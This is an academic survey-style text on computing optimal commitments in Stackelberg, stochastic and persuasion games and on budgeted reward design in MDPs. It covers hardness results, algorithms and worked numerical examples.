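When the agent has a single type with unknown payoffs, the possible commitments divide into regions with flat boundaries, and the agent has a different best response in each region. Letchford and colleagues' algorithm first tries random commitments until it finds a point in every region of reasonable size. It then locates the boundaries by repeatedly halving the distance between points in different regions. After mapping the regions, it finds the best commitment with the usual linear programs. The number of random trials grows in inverse proportion to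 the size of the smallest region the designer wants to find.

If the committing player knows the types' payoffs but not their probabilities, she can learn the probabilities with about $2\tau$ commitments, repeating each one until she has a good estimate of how often each response occurs. To measure how common a type is, she compares the response frequencies under two commitments that only this type responds to differently. She then has all the information she needs, but computing the best commitment from it is still NP-hard.

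A designer who knows neither the payoffs nor the probabilities is much worse off. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, measure her regret, the total value she loses compared with always using the best commitment. If she sees only the agent's responses, her regret can reach the order of $2^{2L}$, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff, even with a small, fixed number of actions and types. In the games that prove this, all types give the response she wants only in one tiny region of commitments. Everywhere else she sees the same behaviour, so she has no better method than searching region by region. With 32-bit payoffs, this could take on the order of $2^{64}$ rounds. Faster computers would not help, because she lacks information.

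The designer does much better if she also learns each agent's type after it has responded. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the average loss per round. In each stage, the algorithm estimates how common the types are, maps the regions for those common enough to matter, and discards commitments it can now tell are poor. Each stage aims for half the error of the one before. The regret is polynomial only if the number of designer actions is fixed. Peng and colleagues showed in 2019 that regret can grow exponentially with that number even when there is a single type.

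### Security games in practice

Paruchuri and colleagues developed a mixed-integer program for the Bayesian problem in 2008. In the simplified form that Letchford and colleagues give, it has one yes-or-no variable for each pair of type and response, marking whether that type gives that response. Ten types with eight responses each need 80 such variables, whereas trying every combination of responses would take about a billion linear programs. The program can still take exponential time in the worst case. Letchford and colleagues point out that the approximation results make this easier to accept, because no efficient method offers a useful guarantee.

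Paruchuri and colleagues' program became the basis of ARMOR, a system at Los Angeles International Airport. Letchford and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the airport used it to place checkpoints at random on entrance roads and to choose routes for dog patrols. Solvers can therefore handle some NP-hard design problems of a useful size. However, an airport has few entrance roads, and its modellers could choose how many types of attacker to include. We also cannot tell from the deployment whether real attackers resembled those types.

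Wrong assumptions about the attacker can affect the method as well as the answer. All the algorithms above assume that the agent maximizes its average payoff, so one of its pure responses is always best. Sinha studies agents that dislike risk. Suppose a poacher can visit two sites. One yields 1 in dry weather and 0 in wet weather, and the other yields the reverse. If wet and dry weather are equally likely, each site yields 0.5 on average. Under one standard measure of risk aversion, either site alone is worth only about 0.38 to the poacher, while splitting visits evenly is worth 0.5, because the expected payoff is then the same in any weather. The best response is therefore a mixture, and a designer who checks only the pure responses will miss it.

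Sinha proves that even an approximately optimal commitment is NP-hard to find in this setting, with a single known agent. He gives an exact formulation and a faster gradient method whose guarantee holds only if it reaches the global optimum. In tests with a limit of one hour per game, the two did about equally well on small and medium instances, and neither was consistently better on the largest. In experiments with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse simulated poachers spread their attacks over more sites, which changed the best patrol plan. Plans that accounted for risk attitudes sometimes gave the defender a better result than plans that ignored them.

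## Commitments that play out over many steps

As the previous section explained, a designer who faces one known agent can find her best commitment by solving one linear program for each of the agent's possible responses. This is not enough when the two sides act over many steps. The designer's promises about later states change what the agent does in earlier ones, so she cannot work out the best commitment for each state separately.

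The standard model is the stochastic game, which extends an MDP so that the designer and the agent each choose an action in every state. The two actions together determine the payoffs and the probability of each next state. The designer commits to a policy for the whole game before play starts.

### Rules that ignore the past

The simplest commitment is a stationary one, in which the designer's behaviour depends only on the current state. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, originally published a theorem that some stationary commitment is always optimal. They withdrew it in a corrected version after Vincent Conitzer suggested a counterexample with three states. With numbers filled in, it works as follows:

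1. In state 1, the agent chooses between L, which gives it 1 and costs the designer 100, and R, which gives both sides 0.
2. In state 2, the designer chooses whether to fine the agent 100, which neither costs her anything nor earns her anything.
3. In state 3, nothing more happens.

The game passes through the states in this order whatever the players do. Under a stationary commitment, the fine cannot depend on what the agent did in state 1, so the agent picks L and the designer loses 100. If the designer can remember the agent's action, she commits to fining the agent after L but not after R. The agent then picks R, and she never has to impose the fine. With larger numbers, the gap between the best commitment and the best stationary one can be arbitrarily large. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) also makes the general point that a designer can punish an agent for an action only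 if her policy can depend on past actions.

Vorobeychik and Singh prove that stationary commitments are enough when both sides have the same payoffs and the same discount factor. The designer can then solve a single MDP as if she chose both sides' actions, and the agent has no reason to depart from the solution. Stationary commitments are also enough when the payoffs are exactly opposed and the discount factors are equal.

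Stationary commitments are not always optimal, but the designer can always write them down, whereas a policy that depends on the whole history may have no finite description. Vorobeychik and Singh compute good stationary commitments by restricting each probability to a few values, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. On random games with six states and two actions per side, this took 25 seconds on average. A nonlinear solver applied to the exact formulation took 33 minutes and found worse commitments.

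### Why working backwards fails

The usual way to solve an MDP with a fixed number of steps is backward induction, which finds the best action in the last states, then in the states just before them, and so on. Dibangoye and colleagues use the centipede game to show how this fails for a designer. The players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking a share of a growing pot or continue to the next state.

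| State | Who chooses | Designer's payoff if the chooser takes | Agent's payoff if the chooser takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Agent | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Designer | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Agent | 2 | 4 |

In state 4 the agent takes, which leaves the designer with 2, so in state 3 she takes 3 instead. The agent foresees this in state 2 and takes 2 rather than wait for 1. The designer foresees that too, so she takes 1 at the start.

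If she instead commits to continuing in both of her states, the agent continues in state 2 because it can get 4 later, and she gets 2. She does better by committing to take in state 3 two thirds of the time. The agent then expects $2/3 \times 1 + 1/3 \times 4 = 2$ from continuing, which is just enough for it to continue, and she expects $2/3 \times 3 + 1/3 \times 2 \approx 2.67$.

Backward induction misses these plans because it treats the agent's arrival in state 3 as given, but the agent will go there only if the designer has promised not to be too greedy. Improving the plan one state at a time also fails. If the designer switches to continuing in state 1 alone, the agent takes in state 2 and she gets 0. If she switches to continuing in state 3 alone, the game still ends in state 1.

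The better plans also require the designer to keep a promise that she would later prefer to break, a problem economists call time inconsistency. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) deals with it by treating her future selves as separate decision-makers and considering only strategies that remain consistent over time. The other models in this section assume that she can commit at the start.

### Memory and signals

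Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, find that how hard it is to compute the best commitment depends on how much of the past the designer can use and on whether she can send the agent signals about what she will do.

| Past steps the designer can use | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | NP-hard (from 3-SAT) | NP-hard (from 3-SAT) |
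| A fixed number | NP-hard (from 3-SAT) | NP-hard (from 3-SAT) |
| All of them | Can be approximated in polynomial time | NP-hard (from Knapsack) |

In a one-shot game with a single known agent, the designer gains nothing by sending signals. After each signal, the agent expects a particular mixture of the designer's actions, and the designer could instead commit to whichever of these mixtures is best for her.

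Signals can help the designer over several steps, but their timing matters. Suppose the agent can stop at once and collect 2, or go on. At the second step it can stop, which gives it 1 and the designer 2, or go on again. At the third step the designer gives it either 3 or nothing. She gains only if the agent stops at the second step. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide whether to give the 3, and tells the agent the result just before its second choice. The agent goes on if the 3 is coming and stops otherwise, so it expects $(3 + 1)/2 = 2$ and is willing to play. The designer gets 1 on average. If she instead tells the agent before its first choice, it stops at once when the 3 is not coming and otherwise goes on to collect it, so she gets nothing. She also gets nothing if she never tells it. Going on at the second step would then be worth 1.5 to the agent, so it would never stop there, and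 since 1.5 is less than 2 it stops at the start.

### A clause as a game

The proof for stationary commitments turns a 3-SAT formula into a stochastic game. Chance first picks one of the clauses, each with equal probability. Take the clause ($x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$). The designer picks one of its three literals and the agent answers + or −. Leaving out discounting, the outcomes are:

| Designer picks | Agent answers + | Agent answers − |
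|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Designer gets 1, game moves to state $x_1$ | Agent gets 1, game ends |
| not $x_2$ | Designer gets 1, game ends | No payoffs, game moves to state $x_2$ |
| $x_3$ | Designer gets 1, game moves to state $x_3$ | Agent gets 1, game ends |

In each variable's state, the designer chooses "true", which gives the agent 1, or "false", which gives it 0, and the game ends. (The agent can also answer about a literal that the designer did not pick, but this gives both sides 0.)

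Suppose she picks $x_1$ in the clause. If she has committed to "true" in state $x_1$, the agent gets 1 from either answer, so under the optimistic convention it chooses + and she gets 1. If there is any chance that she will play "false" in state $x_1$, the agent prefers the certain 1 from answering −, and she gets nothing. Now suppose she picks the literal "not $x_2$". If she has committed to "false" in state $x_2$, the agent gets 0 from either answer and chooses +. Otherwise it answers −, which gives it a chance of collecting 1 in state $x_2$.

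The designer therefore receives 1 for a clause if her commitments make at least one of its literals true, and 0 otherwise. Her expected payoff is the share of clauses she satisfies, so she can reach 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

This works only if the designer has to behave the same way in state $x_1$ whichever clause led there. If another clause contains "not $x_1$", a designer with memory could play "true" after the first clause and "false" after the other, satisfying both. Letchford and colleagues extend the proof to a designer who remembers $h$ steps by inserting $h$ empty states before each variable's state, so that she has forgotten the clause by the time she gets there. No number of empty states is enough if her memory is unlimited.

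The Knapsack proof still holds with unlimited memory because each state in its game can be reached by only one route, so remembering the route adds no information. The designer earns an item's value by making a threat that reduces what the agent expects from playing, and the agent refuses to play if the threats add up to more than the weight limit. With signals, she could make each threat only some of the time and tell the agent when it applies. This would amount to packing a fraction of an item, and Knapsack is easy to solve when items can be split.

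Some of these games are easier than the table suggests, even without signals. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) gives an algorithm for turn-based games in which each state can be reached by only one route, as in the Knapsack proof. The algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best commitment in time that grows with the cube of $1/\varepsilon$. Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for commitments with memory in games on graphs, and treat games with chance moves separately, by approximation. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) covers two sides repeating the same one-step game, and approximates the best commitment in time polynomial in the number of rounds.

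### Remembering only what the agent is owed

With unlimited memory, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. But if the designer can also send signals, she needs to store only the current state and a promise, which is the total payoff the agent can expect from then on. In Conitzer's example, the promise in state 2 is 0 after R and −100 after L.

For each state, Letchford and colleagues' algorithm keeps the set of value pairs, one value for the designer and one for the agent, that some continuation might deliver. It starts with sets that are too large and repeatedly removes pairs that would require the agent to act against its own interest. Signals make these sets convex, because the designer can choose at random between two continuations and tell the agent which one applies. This allows the algorithm to remove pairs using linear programs. The exact sets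 may gain corners with every round, so the algorithm fixes the directions of their sides in advance and accepts a small error.

Letchford and colleagues slightly modify QPACE, an algorithm for games without commitment, by deleting the conditions that require the designer's actions to be in her interest at every step. The modified algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ in polynomial time, but the agent may still gain up to $\varepsilon$ by departing from the plan. In tests on small random games, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, the number of joint actions and $1/\varepsilon$.

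### Planning over all possible responses

Dibangoye and colleagues developed a method for designers who cannot send signals. It replaces the game's states with "credible sets". Each set contains every situation that the agent's possible responses could have produced, given the designer's commitments so far, together with what each side has collected.

In the centipede game, suppose the designer continues in state 1. After the agent's move, the credible set has two entries, one where the agent has taken 2 and the game is over, and one where the game is in state 3. If the designer plans to take in state 3, the agent can end with 2, which leaves her 0, or with 1, which gives her 3. The agent prefers 2, so this plan is worth 0 to her. If she plans to continue in state 3, the agent can also reach its best outcome, which gives it 4 and her 2, so this plan is worth 2 to her. The calculation works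 because it determines the agent's choices only after the designer's whole plan is fixed.

The designer now faces an MDP in which she is the only decision-maker and each credible set is a state. Backward induction is valid again, but there are infinitely many credible sets if she can randomize. The algorithm therefore uses a sample of them, and its error is at most proportional to the largest distance between any credible set and the nearest one in the sample. Each update still requires solving a mixed-integer linear program.

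Dibangoye and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to find the best commitment that is both memoryless and deterministic, which means that it prescribes one fixed action in each state. They start from the Hamiltonian cycle problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network can visit every junction exactly once. In their game the designer travels through the network, earns 1 each time she leaves the starting point, and discounts by half at every step. A loop of $n$ junctions then earns

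$$1 + 2^{-n} + 2^{-2n} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-n}}.$$

In a network with four junctions, only the full loop earns exactly 16/15. Shorter loops earn at least 8/7, and a route that never returns earns 1.

The agent chooses only once, at the start, whether to let the designer travel. If it refuses, it gets 0 and she gets 1/15. If it agrees, it gets 16/15 minus her payoff, so it agrees only if her payoff is at most 16/15. She can therefore secure 16/15 exactly when the network has a full loop.

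Dibangoye and colleagues used five small games to compare their method, with and without memory, to backward induction and other approaches. The table gives the designer's value over six steps, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

| Game | Credible sets, with memory | Credible sets, memoryless | Backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 (3.68) | 4.67 (0.11) | 1 (0.17) |
| Match | 0 (0.03) | −2,000 (0.03) | −2,000 (0.03) |
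| Dec-Tiger | 120 (0.45) | 120 (0.30) | 120 (0.20) |
| MABC | 5.93 (208.6) | 5.93 (0.59) | 5.93 (0.09) |
| Patrolling | 0 (66.23) | 0 (4.0) | 0 (0.14) |

Memory made a difference only in Match. In the last three games, the two sides either share the same goal or are direct opponents, so backward induction was enough and planning with memory only took longer. With three or more steps, two exact methods that cover the full space of strategies did not finish any of the games within ten minutes. Six steps is very short, and the 209 seconds for MABC suggest that the version with memory would take too long to solve much longer games.

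### Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

The difficulties in this section arise because the agent cares about later steps. A short-sighted agent considers only its immediate reward and ignores promises, so the designer can work out what she can get it to do in each state separately, then plan over these options as in an ordinary MDP.

In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) study a designer who influences the agent with information instead of penalties, as a navigation app can when it sees traffic that drivers cannot. The designer commits to a rule for what to reveal in each state. If the agent ignores the future, she can find the best rule in polynomial time. If the agent is far-sighted and her rule is memoryless, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of $1/\lambda^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best value for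 any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, where $\lambda$ is the number of states in which she has private information. This holds for any fixed discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, even if her private information is always a single yes-or-no fact. Gan and colleagues call this a "phase transition" between agents that ignore the future and agents that give it any weight.

In one example, the designer wants the agent to go from state 0 through state 1 to state 2. Two of the actions in state 0 lead to state 1. One gives the agent a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1, and only the designer can see which is which. If she always reveals the good action, a short-sighted agent takes it and then moves on to state 2, and she gets 6. A far-sighted agent keeps returning to state 0 to be shown the good action again, and she gets only 4/3. She can prevent this by threatening to stop revealing the good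 action if the agent ever ignores her advice to move on to state 2.

Gan and colleagues show how to compute threats of this kind in polynomial time. These threats guarantee the designer as much as she would get from an agent that plans ahead but expects no further information. They may not be the best rules available, though, and the best rule with any fixed amount of memory is also NP-hard to approximate.

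Unlimited memory makes the problem easier, as in the table from Letchford and colleagues. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies persuasion over a fixed number of steps, where the designer's advice can depend on the whole history. Its algorithm tracks a promise instead of the history and runs in time polynomial in the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$. It finds a rule that is at least as good as the best one and under which the agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by ignoring the advice.

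Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) obtain a similar result for payments in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*. Their designer cannot see the agent's actions, so she pays according to the states that follow. The best memoryless payment rule can be worse than one with memory, and it is NP-hard to approximate beyond some constant factor. With memory, the designer can round promises to a grid and fill in a table with one entry for each step, state and promise. Because of the rounding, the agent may be able to gain up to $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. To remove this gain, the designer cuts every payment by a fraction $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, gives the agent the same fraction of her own reward, and recomputes her recommendations. Any action the agent now prefers cannot hurt her much, because the agent shares in her reward. If she earns at most 1 per step,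 the change reduces her total payoff by at most $(H+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ over $H$ steps, which is 0.1 for nine steps and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

An agent that plans further ahead is therefore not always worse for the designer. In Conitzer's example, a short-sighted agent takes L whatever she threatens, so no policy can save her the 100. A far-sighted agent responds to the threat, but it can also exploit predictable gaps in her policy. Vorobeychik and Singh model a patrol boat that guards five sites around New York Harbor and cannot travel directly between the two most valuable ones. A patient attacker waits to attack until the boat has committed to one of them.

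*Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one side's gain is the other's loss at every step, but the designer discounts the future less than the agent does. Her best commitment may then need both memory and randomness, and finding it is NP-hard even if she may use general strategies. If she can also pay the agent, and the two discount factors are not almost equal, the problem is no harder than solving a classical discounted game. However, if she has to use a stationary strategy, the problem with payments is NP-complete.

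The efficient methods for far-sighted agents require the designer to record her promises and the agent to believe she will honour them. In the centipede game, she would gain 1 by taking in state 3 after promising to continue. An agent that looks far enough ahead to respond to the promise can also see this gain, so it has reason to trust her only if something prevents her from breaking the promise.

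## Reward design in Markov decision processes under a budget

In reward design, the designer acts only once, whereas in the previous section's games both sides act in every state. She attaches bonuses or penalties to the states or actions of an MDP, and the agent then plans its best policy under the changed rewards. If she knows which policy she wants, a linear program finds the smallest change to the rewards that induces it. If she has a limited budget and must also choose the target policy, her problem is NP-hard, although she can efficiently approximate the optimum in some kinds of MDP.

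### Inducing a known policy

Suppose the designer wants the agent to follow a policy $\pi$. Let $R$ be the agent's own reward in each state and $\Delta$ the bonus she adds there. While the agent follows $\pi$, its transition probabilities $P_\pi$ are fixed, so the value of each state is a linear function of the bonuses, $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(R + \Delta)$. The policy is a best response exactly when no change of action in a single state would lead the agent to better states on average:

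$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(R + \Delta) \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities of action $a$. With 20 states and five actions, this gives 80 linear inequalities. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, add a limit on expected spending and use a linear program to find the bonuses with the lowest expected cost. They replace the zero on the right with a small $\varepsilon$, so that the agent strictly prefers $\pi$.

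Bonuses on states cannot strictly induce every policy. Suppose there are two states and the agent can stay or move to the other one. If staying is best in both, each state must be worth at least as much as the other, so they are worth the same and the agent is indifferent between staying and moving. Bonuses on actions avoid this problem because the designer can reward staying directly.

With bonuses on actions, a formula gives the lowest expected payment. Let $V^*(s)$ be what state $s$ is worth to the agent before any bonuses, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. In each state, the designer offers a bonus of

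$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s))$$

on the target action and nothing on the others. If the agent's best action is worth 10 and the target action 7, the bonus is 3. The state is still worth 10 to the agent, so the bonus doesn't disturb any choice the agent makes earlier. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, build one of their algorithms on this property. No scheme made up only of bonuses can cost less in expectation, because the agent can always ignore the bonuses and collect $V^*$.

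If penalties can be of any size, a large penalty on all other actions is again enough. With agent rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, any penalty above 10 is large enough, because no policy can earn a total discounted reward of more than 10.

### Where the difficulty comes from

For a fixed target policy, a budget only adds one more linear constraint, and so does a rule that some bonuses must be equal or zero. The difficulty arises when the designer has to choose the target. Without limits, she can compute the policy that is best for her and induce it, but if doing so would exceed the budget, she has to find the best policy that the budget allows. Twenty states and five actions give $5^{20}$ policies, so trying each one would mean solving about 95 trillion linear programs.

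Restrictions on where bonuses can go have a similar effect. If the designer can reward only the agent's arrival in a state, a bonus meant to influence one decision also affects every other decision that can lead to that state. No budget is then large enough to induce some policies, and inducing others has side effects.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, call the problem of choosing the target policy "value-based policy teaching". The designer puts nonnegative bonuses on states to make the agent's policy as valuable to her as possible. The expected discounted total of the bonuses the agent collects may not exceed a limit.

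### A knapsack inside an MDP

Zhang and Parkes prove that this problem is NP-hard by a reduction from Knapsack. The agent passes $n$ items one at a time and takes or leaves each one. Taking item $i$ has a discounted value of $-c_i$ to the agent and $v_i$ to the designer. To cancel the discounting, the actual rewards are $-c_i\gamma^{-i}$ and $v_i\gamma^{-i}$. For example, if $\gamma = 1/2$ and $c_2 = 4$, the agent's reward for taking the second item is −16. The amounts below are all discounted to the start.

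Suppose there are three items with costs 5, 4 and 4 and values 8, 6 and 6, and the designer's budget is 8.

| Items the agent takes | Bonuses needed | Designer's value | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Item 2 or item 3 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Item 1 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Items 2 and 3 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| Item 1 and one other | 9 | 14 | No |
| All three | 13 | 20 | No |

Without bonuses, the agent takes nothing. A designer who chooses items by value per unit of cost starts with item 1, which has a ratio of 1.6, compared with 1.5 for the others. This leaves 3 in her budget, too little for a second item, so she ends up with a value of 8. The best choice is to pay for items 2 and 3, which gives her a value of 12.

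The policies that the designer can induce within the budget correspond to the selections that fit in the knapsack. If a selection fits, the designer can offer $c_i$ for each item in it, and the agent is willing to take exactly those items. Conversely, suppose that some bonuses lead the agent to take a set of items. The agent could have received at least 0 by taking nothing, so the bonuses it collects must cover the cost of the whole set. Those bonuses are within the budget, so the set fits. An efficient algorithm for the designer's problem would therefore solve Knapsack. The agent's problem is trivial here, and the MDP is deterministic.

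### An exact method and its limits

Zhang and Parkes solve the problem with a mixed-integer program. For each state $s$ and action $a$, a variable $X_{sa}$ is 1 if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and 0 otherwise. The program keeps track of three values for each state, namely what it is worth to the agent, what it is worth to the designer and how much the designer expects to pay from there on. For the designer's value $V_G$, the constraints are

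$$-M(1 - X_{sa}) \ \le\ V_G(s) - Q_G(s,a) \ \le\ M(1 - X_{sa}).$$

As in the big-M encoding, the constraint sets the state's value equal to that of action $a$ if $X_{sa} = 1$ and has no effect if $X_{sa} = 0$. The other two values have constraints of the same form. The agent's value must also be at least $Q(s,a)$ for every action, so the chosen action is a best response.

Choosing $M$ is easier in an MDP than in general bilevel programs because every value lies between the smallest and the largest reward, each divided by $1 - \gamma$. But this range widens as the agent becomes more patient. The factor $1/(1 - \gamma)$ is about 3.3 when $\gamma = 0.7$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A wider range calls for a larger $M$, which weakens the bounds the solver uses.

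In the tests, a child walks home from school across a grid and likes to stop at the park, while the parents offer rewards for coming straight home. With $\gamma = 0.7$ and five actions, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes, so the time roughly doubled with each added state. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more states in the same time. When the designer doesn't know the agent's rewards, the method can also learn from the agent's responses to trial bonuses.

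### When the designer pays out of her own pocket

So far the designer has maximized the value she gets from the agent's behavior within her budget. She might instead want to maximize her net payoff, which is that value minus her expected payments. Zhang and Parkes show that this is still NP-hard with a spending limit. In their proof, item $i$ is worth $v_i + c_i$ to the designer, so she keeps $v_i$ after paying the agent's cost $c_i$. They left open how hard the problem is without a limit.

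Later papers solve related problems. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) study a designer who offers a new contract at each step instead of committing in advance. For a process with $T$ steps, they find an equilibrium by solving the designer's MDP and the agent's MDP in turn, at most $T+1$ times. Bollini and colleagues assume that the designer commits in advance but cannot see the agent's actions. Neither paper answers the question as Zhang and Parkes asked it. Two short arguments are enough to answer it, and the answer depends on whether the designer can put bonuses on actions or only on states.

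If she can put them on actions, the problem is easy. Inducing a policy $\pi$ costs her the difference between $V^*$ and what $\pi$ is worth to the agent without bonuses, both measured from the start. Her net payoff is therefore

$$V_G^{\pi} - \bigl(V^* - V_R^{\pi}\bigr) = V_{G+R}^{\pi} - V^*,$$

where $V_G^\pi$ and $V_R^\pi$ are the values of $\pi$ under her rewards $G$ and the agent's rewards $R$. Since $V^*$ does not depend on $\pi$, she only has to solve an ordinary MDP whose reward is the sum of the two sides' rewards. In the knapsack example, every item is worth more to her than it costs the agent, so she pays 13 for all three and keeps 7. With no budget, the items no longer compete with one another.

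If bonuses can go only on states, the problem is NP-hard. Take any graph, and let chance start the agent at one of its vertices or edges, with each edge twice as likely as each vertex. The agent then makes one choice:

| Start | Choice | Agent's reward | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex $v$ | Enter state $v$ | 0 | 2 |
| Vertex $v$ | Stay out | 1 | 0 |
| Edge between $u$ and $v$ | Enter $u$ or $v$, with equal chances | 0 | 2 |
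| Edge between $u$ and $v$ | Stay out | 1/2 | 2 |

Staying out leads to a different state for each starting point. A bonus of 1 in state $v$ persuades an agent that starts at vertex $v$ to enter, and the designer gains 1 after paying it. But an agent that starts at an edge can collect the same bonus. If only one end of the edge has a bonus, entering is worth 1/2, the same as staying out, so under the optimistic convention the agent stays out and the designer pays nothing. If both ends have a bonus, entering is worth 1, so the designer must either pay the agent 1/2 to stay out or let it enter and pay 1. Because the agent is twice as likely to start at a given edge as at a given vertex, this loss at least cancels the gain from one vertex.

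The designer therefore does best by placing bonuses on a largest independent set. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding a largest one is NP-hard. With three vertices connected in a row, she gains 2 units by placing bonuses on the two outer ones. If she places bonuses on all three, she gains 3 but loses 2 on the edges, for a net gain of 1.

Hidden actions are another reason the simple formula fails. In the hardness proof by Bollini and colleagues, full effort costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, while half effort costs 1/8 and succeeds half the time. A designer who can pay only for success must offer at least 3/4 to make full effort the agent's best choice, which leaves the agent a surplus of at least 1/4. The prospect of this surplus also influences which states the agent goes to, so the designer's choices in different states depend on each other.

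### Splitting a budget over a tree

Ben-Porat and colleagues instead use the budget $B$ to cap the total of all bonuses the designer offers on actions, including any the agent never collects. The process lasts a fixed number of steps, and the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor.

This version is NP-hard even if the agent makes only one decision. Suppose the agent is offered one of the three items above, chosen uniformly at random, and either takes it or leaves it. The designer must set her bonuses in advance, so she must again choose which items to pay for with a budget of 8. If her bonuses total 8, her expected payment is only $8/3$, because the agent sees only one item, but the full 8 counts against her budget.

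This example is a stochastic tree, an MDP in which moves can be random but every state can be reached from only one earlier state. For such trees, Ben-Porat and colleagues developed an algorithm called STAR:

1. It computes the agent's values without bonuses. These give the bonus needed for each action in each state.
2. It works from the ends of the tree towards the start. For each state and each budget that is a multiple of $\varepsilon$, it records the most the designer can get from there on.
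3. Where an action can lead to several states, it finds the best way to divide the remaining budget among them.

Step 1 works because, as shown above, the right bonus in a state doesn't change that state's value to the agent. The algorithm can therefore compute each bonus without knowing the bonuses in other states.

Rounding a bonus up to a multiple of $\varepsilon$ adds less than $\varepsilon$ per state. With a budget of $B(1+\alpha)$, STAR guarantees the designer at least the best value she could get with $B$. The running time is on the order of

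$$|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{S}|\,k\,\bigl(|\mathcal{S}|/\alpha\bigr)^3$$

for trees with at most $k$ branches per state. With 100 states, five actions, two branches and 10 per cent of extra budget, this comes to about a trillion steps, or 17 minutes at a billion steps per second.

The method does not work for MDPs in which different routes lead to the same state. STAR would give such a state a separate budget for each route, and it could also spend more than necessary. Suppose chance puts the agent at one of two junctions. Each has an exit worth 1 to the agent and a road worth 0, and both roads lead to the same depot. The designer could get the agent to the depot by offering 1 on each road, for a total of 2, but a single bonus of 1 at the depot works for both junctions.

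### Deterministic processes

If nothing in the MDP is random, each policy follows a single path. With a budget of $B$, the designer can then induce a path exactly when that path is worth at most $B$ less to the agent than the agent's favorite path, so she no longer has to consider how to divide the budget among states. If the process is also a tree, it has no more paths than states, and she can check them all. In general, though, there can be exponentially many paths, and Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard. They reduce from the problem of finding the shortest path whose total weight stays below a limit.

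Their second algorithm, DFAR, works backwards from the end and records, for each state, the pairs of totals that the two sides can still earn. It discards any pair for which another is at least as good for both sides and better for one. In the knapsack example, the eight possible selections leave six pairs at the start, with the agent's total first:

$$(0,0),\quad (-4,6),\quad (-5,8),\quad (-8,12),\quad (-9,14),\quad (-13,20).$$

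With a budget of 8, the designer picks $(-8, 12)$, the pair with the highest second number among those where the agent loses at most 8.

The lists stay short if all rewards are multiples of some $\varepsilon$. When no step earns either side more than 1 and there are $H$ steps, each list has at most about $2H/\varepsilon$ pairs, and DFAR finds the exact optimum. For other rewards, it rounds first. It then needs a budget of $B + H\varepsilon$ to come within $H\varepsilon$ of the best value for $B$. In a process that never returns to the same state, the running time is on the order of

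$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the process can revisit states, the algorithm copies each state for every step, which multiplies the running time by $H$. With 1,000 states, ten actions, 50 steps and a total error of 0.1, the version without revisits takes about five billion operations. The published tests used 10,000 much smaller random processes, each with five layers of ten states, so that exhaustive search could find the true optimum for comparison.

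### Why rounding works here

Both algorithms can round because choices in different parts of the process affect one another only through the budget. One or two numbers can summarize everything decided in one part, and small errors in those numbers add up to a small total error. Knapsack has an approximation scheme for the same reason. In the graph problems behind the results on unknown agent types, however, each choice rules out particular other choices, and the list of excluded choices can't be summarized briefly.

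The survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) describes contracts between a designer with a budget and several agents, each of whom can choose among several actions. If the rewards from the agents' work simply add up, an approximation scheme exists for any budget. If each contribution is worth less the more the others have done, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum. A fixed share is possible with such rewards if there is no budget limit or if each agent has only two actions.

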